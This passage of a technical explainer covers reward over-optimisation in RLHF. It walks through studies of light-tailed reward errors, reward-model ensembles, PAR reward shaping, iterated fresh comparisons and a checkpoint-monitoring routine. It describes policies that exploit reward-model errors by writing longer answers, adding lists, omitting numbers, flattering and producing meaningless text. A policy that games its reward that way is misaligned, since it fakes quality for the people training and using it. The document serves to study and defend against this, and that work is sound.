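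Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition, and errors that average zero at every level of quality can still fail to meet it. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all others. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but strong selection picks middling answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality then returns to zero. Direct calculation shows that it instead settles at one standard deviation above average, but it still stops growing.

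The researchers tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are less realistic than text written by a chat model.

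They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points. With a heavy tail, a policy could instead gain a lot of reward with little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and the tests measured the scores rather than their errors.

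Light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the reward model's errors are linked to quality, so that the answers it overrates most also tend to be bad. A KL limit can stop the policy before it reaches such answers, but the team still has to measure quality to find the right limit.

### Several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If their errors differ, an answer that exploits one model will usually get a lower score from the others. Coste and colleagues compared the plain average with two cautious ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

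$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

Two methods for limiting exploitation combine the scores of several reward models. The first uses the lowest score. The second uses the average, $\bar R$, minus the variance times a coefficient $\lambda$. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and give another 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0. The second answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because of a single extreme score. With the lowest score, the first answer gets 0.9 and the second gets 0.1. With the variance penalty and $\lambda=0.5$, the first gets 1.0 and the second gets −0.6.

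Scores from different reward models must have a common zero before their minimum or median is meaningful. Otherwise the lowest score might come from the model with the lowest arbitrary constant for that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero.

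Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the new head's initial weights and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the reward models had 44 million. The researchers tested best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The gold score never fell with either cautious method, but it fell with the plain average when the labels were noisy. Ensembles achieved a final gold score about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones.

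With PPO, the cautious ensemble methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large. Ensembles of four or five reward models worked clearly better than ensembles of three, and the gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters.

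Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to select the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, so they also shared more errors.

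In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, a single reward model of the largest size chose summaries that beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble whose members came from five separate pretraining runs reached 90%. The method of combining scores mattered less than the choice of members, and the plain average was usually the best method or close to it.

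PPO still exploited errors that all the members shared:

- In the assistant task, about half of the policy's answers came to contain lists, against about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to contradict.

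The ensemble drifted in these directions along with its members. Disagreement among the members shows where the training data don't determine the score, but far from that data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The two studies' results differ partly because of their labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and averaging is best at removing random errors. They also trained each reward model for five epochs, which gives a network ample time to memorise wrong labels and may have made the single models unusually easy to exploit. Human judges, however, make systematic errors, which every member of an ensemble learns. An ensemble therefore protects against errors that vary between training runs, and a team worried about its judges' biases would do better to spend the money on better judgements.

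An ensemble of reward models needs more memory and compute with each model added. Five models of 8 billion parameters take about 80 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 GB for one, and each has to score every answer. Most teams cannot afford to pretrain each model separately, but they could probably get similar diversity by starting from different model families.

Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with a separate linear head for each member and takes the minimum of their scores. Each member can instead have its own set of LoRA weights. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles limited reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding, since members that share fewer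 weights can differ more. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one reward model.

### Reshaping the score

A team can also keep its single reward model and change how the score becomes a reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, called preference as reward (PAR), uses

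$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big),$$

where the $M$ reference answers come from the starting model and respond to the same prompt. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge would prefer the policy's answer to that reference answer. The subtraction also removes the prompt's arbitrary constant, as it does in GRPO.

With one reference answer, a policy answer that has the same score receives a reward of 0.5. The reward rises to 0.73 if the policy answer scores one point higher, 0.982 if it scores four points higher and 0.998 if it scores six points higher. The first point of improvement therefore adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from four points to six adds less than 0.02. A policy that has found an error in the reward model that gives its answers very high scores gains little by exploiting it further.

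Limiting rewards also keeps the critic's training stable. The critic learns by reducing squared errors, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training, making its predictions and the advantages that depend on them unstable. Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem that the variance of the sum of rewards is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At their setting of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to be much use. A simpler and tighter bound comes from the shaped score itself, which arrives once per answer and lies between 0 and 1, so apart from the KL penalty its variance can't exceed 0.25.

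In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model was right on about 70% of test pairs. The table shows how often, after a correction for length, DeepSeek-V3 preferred each policy's answers to the SFT model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test of general requests.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length (SFT model = 1) |
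|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The policy trained on the raw score eventually wrote text with almost no meaning. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, for example, it strung together technical and cosmic phrases. Clipping did not help, probably because the limits depended on recent scores and rose with them. When training continued for a second epoch, the win rates for weight averaging and rescaling declined, while PAR's stayed high.

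The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates what a team would gain over a well-tuned run, because all these runs used a weak KL coefficient of 0.005. In a separate test with the raw score, Fu and colleagues got a better win rate by raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and capping the reward had a similar effect.

PAR also strengthens the KL penalty without changing its coefficient. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a coefficient of 0.005 is equivalent to one of at least 0.02 on the raw score. At a lead of four points, the slope is 0.018 and the equivalent coefficient is 0.28. Some of PAR's benefit may therefore come from a penalty that gets stronger as the score rises.

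Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness data with four base models. With PPO and raw scores, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 collapsed after about 2,600 steps and its win rate fell to zero. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also collapsed, but kept a win rate above 60% when trained with PAR. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 did not collapse with either reward, and PAR made little difference.

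The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen did slightly better without PAR, at 84% compared with 81%. These results support the idea that PAR helps mainly by steadying the critic, but the smaller effect may also be because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the levelling off. If two answers lead the reference by four and six points, PAR gives them almost equal rewards, but GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and 1, as it would with the raw scores.

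PAR requires little extra computation. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, and a team can generate and score the reference answers before training begins. But PAR has little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer during training. It also never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher. If the reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, training with PAR still rewards flattery, though less strongly at high scores. Best-of-N selects the same answer with or without PAR because the ranking is unchanged.

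### Fresh comparisons

None of these measures corrects the reward model. To correct it, a team has to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Stiennon and colleagues and Meta both did this in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests how to organise the rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million and a gold model with 7 billion. Each of four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the reward model itself was almost the only limit on exploitation.

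In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each policy started again from the SFT model. Gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But pooling also increases the data from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, which may explain most of its advantage. Training each reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons tests the effect of fresh data better, and this also improved greatly on the first round, with no more data than the first reward model had. By the rule of Aouad and colleagues, four times as many comparisons would justify only 1.4 more nats of divergence, whereas comparisons of the policy's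 own answers made far longer training safe in this experiment.

The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead of pooling the data. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or weights was no better than using the latest model alone. By the fourth round, averaging the larger models' scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling the data.

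In these experiments, the most reliable choice was to start each new policy from the same early model, as Anthropic did in every round in 2022. When each policy continued from the previous one, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers were probably so alike that the better reward model had little variety to select from. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady progress but couldn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

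A restart discards computing time, and pooling comparisons from all rounds means each reward model takes more computation to train than the last. Over four rounds of equal size, the reward models process ten rounds' worth of comparisons instead of four. For most teams, the human judges will cost more than the extra computing from either, and training has to wait for their judgements.

The simulated judge in this study never made a mistake. Human judges do, and fresh comparisons correct only the errors that they notice.

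### A monitoring routine

The four measures all work better if the team notices trouble early. About ten times in a run, it should save a checkpoint, generate answers to the same few hundred prompts, which it keeps out of training, and plot four quantities on one time axis:

1. **The proxy reward**, as the raw score before any reshaping or KL penalty.
2. **The KL divergence** from the starting model.
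3. **The average length** of the answers, with the share that reach the length limit.
4. **An independent judgement**, such as the share of answers that a judge prefers to the SFT model's.

The judge must not have learned from the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: a large reward model trained on the same comparisons and a general language model that had not seen them. The general model's verdicts revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policy diverged. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts. When Fu and colleagues checked 200 answers, two of the researchers each agreed with the language model about 75% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

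With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so a small drop at one checkpoint could easily be noise. Unless the first drop is very large, the team should wait for a second before acting. For PPO runs, the team should also plot the critic's error on new answers.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Score and win rate both rise | the policy is improving | continue |
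| Score rises, win rate falls at two checkpoints in a row | the policy is exploiting the reward model | stop, and return to the checkpoint with the best win rate |
| The same, but before the policy is good enough to use | the reward model is unreliable on the policy's answers | collect comparisons of those answers and retrain |
| Score and win rate fall together, and the critic's error jumps | the critic has become unstable | return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the critic |
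| Score and length rise, win rate at equal length stays flat | the reward model favours length | correct the length bias |
| Divergence rises, score stays flat | updates change the policy without improving it | lower the learning rate or strengthen the KL penalty |

The score distinguishes exploitation from a failing critic, because a policy that exploits the reward model raises the score, while a policy with a bad critic eventually can't. Both problems appeared in one run when Fu and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic. The raw score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. The score then dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate eventually reached 40%. A team watching only the score would not have noticed a problem until the score dropped, some 2,000 steps after the exploitation began.

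If the critic is at fault, new comparisons won't help. The team should limit the reward, retrain the critic with the policy frozen, and resume from a checkpoint before the critic's error jumped. A run without a critic can also collapse, in which case the learning rate is a more likely cause.

With PAR, a team can stop training when the shaped reward levels off, and needs fewer outside tests to decide when to stop. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the policy still had a high win rate at that point. Their reward model's predictions matched the judged win rates until the predicted chance of the policy's answers being preferred reached about 80%, and were less reliable above that.

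Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can warn of exploitation without input from judges. In Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average score, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. A team with a single reward model can get a similar signal by scoring checkpoints with a second one that is not used in training, preferably built on a different pretrained model. If the two models' scores diverge, the answers they disagree on most are the ones to send to the judges. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both models may have learned the same error.

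When the curves show that new data is needed, the team should have judges compare the policy's highest-scoring answers with ordinary ones and add their choices to the existing comparisons. It can then retrain the reward model on the whole set and start training the next policy from the SFT model.
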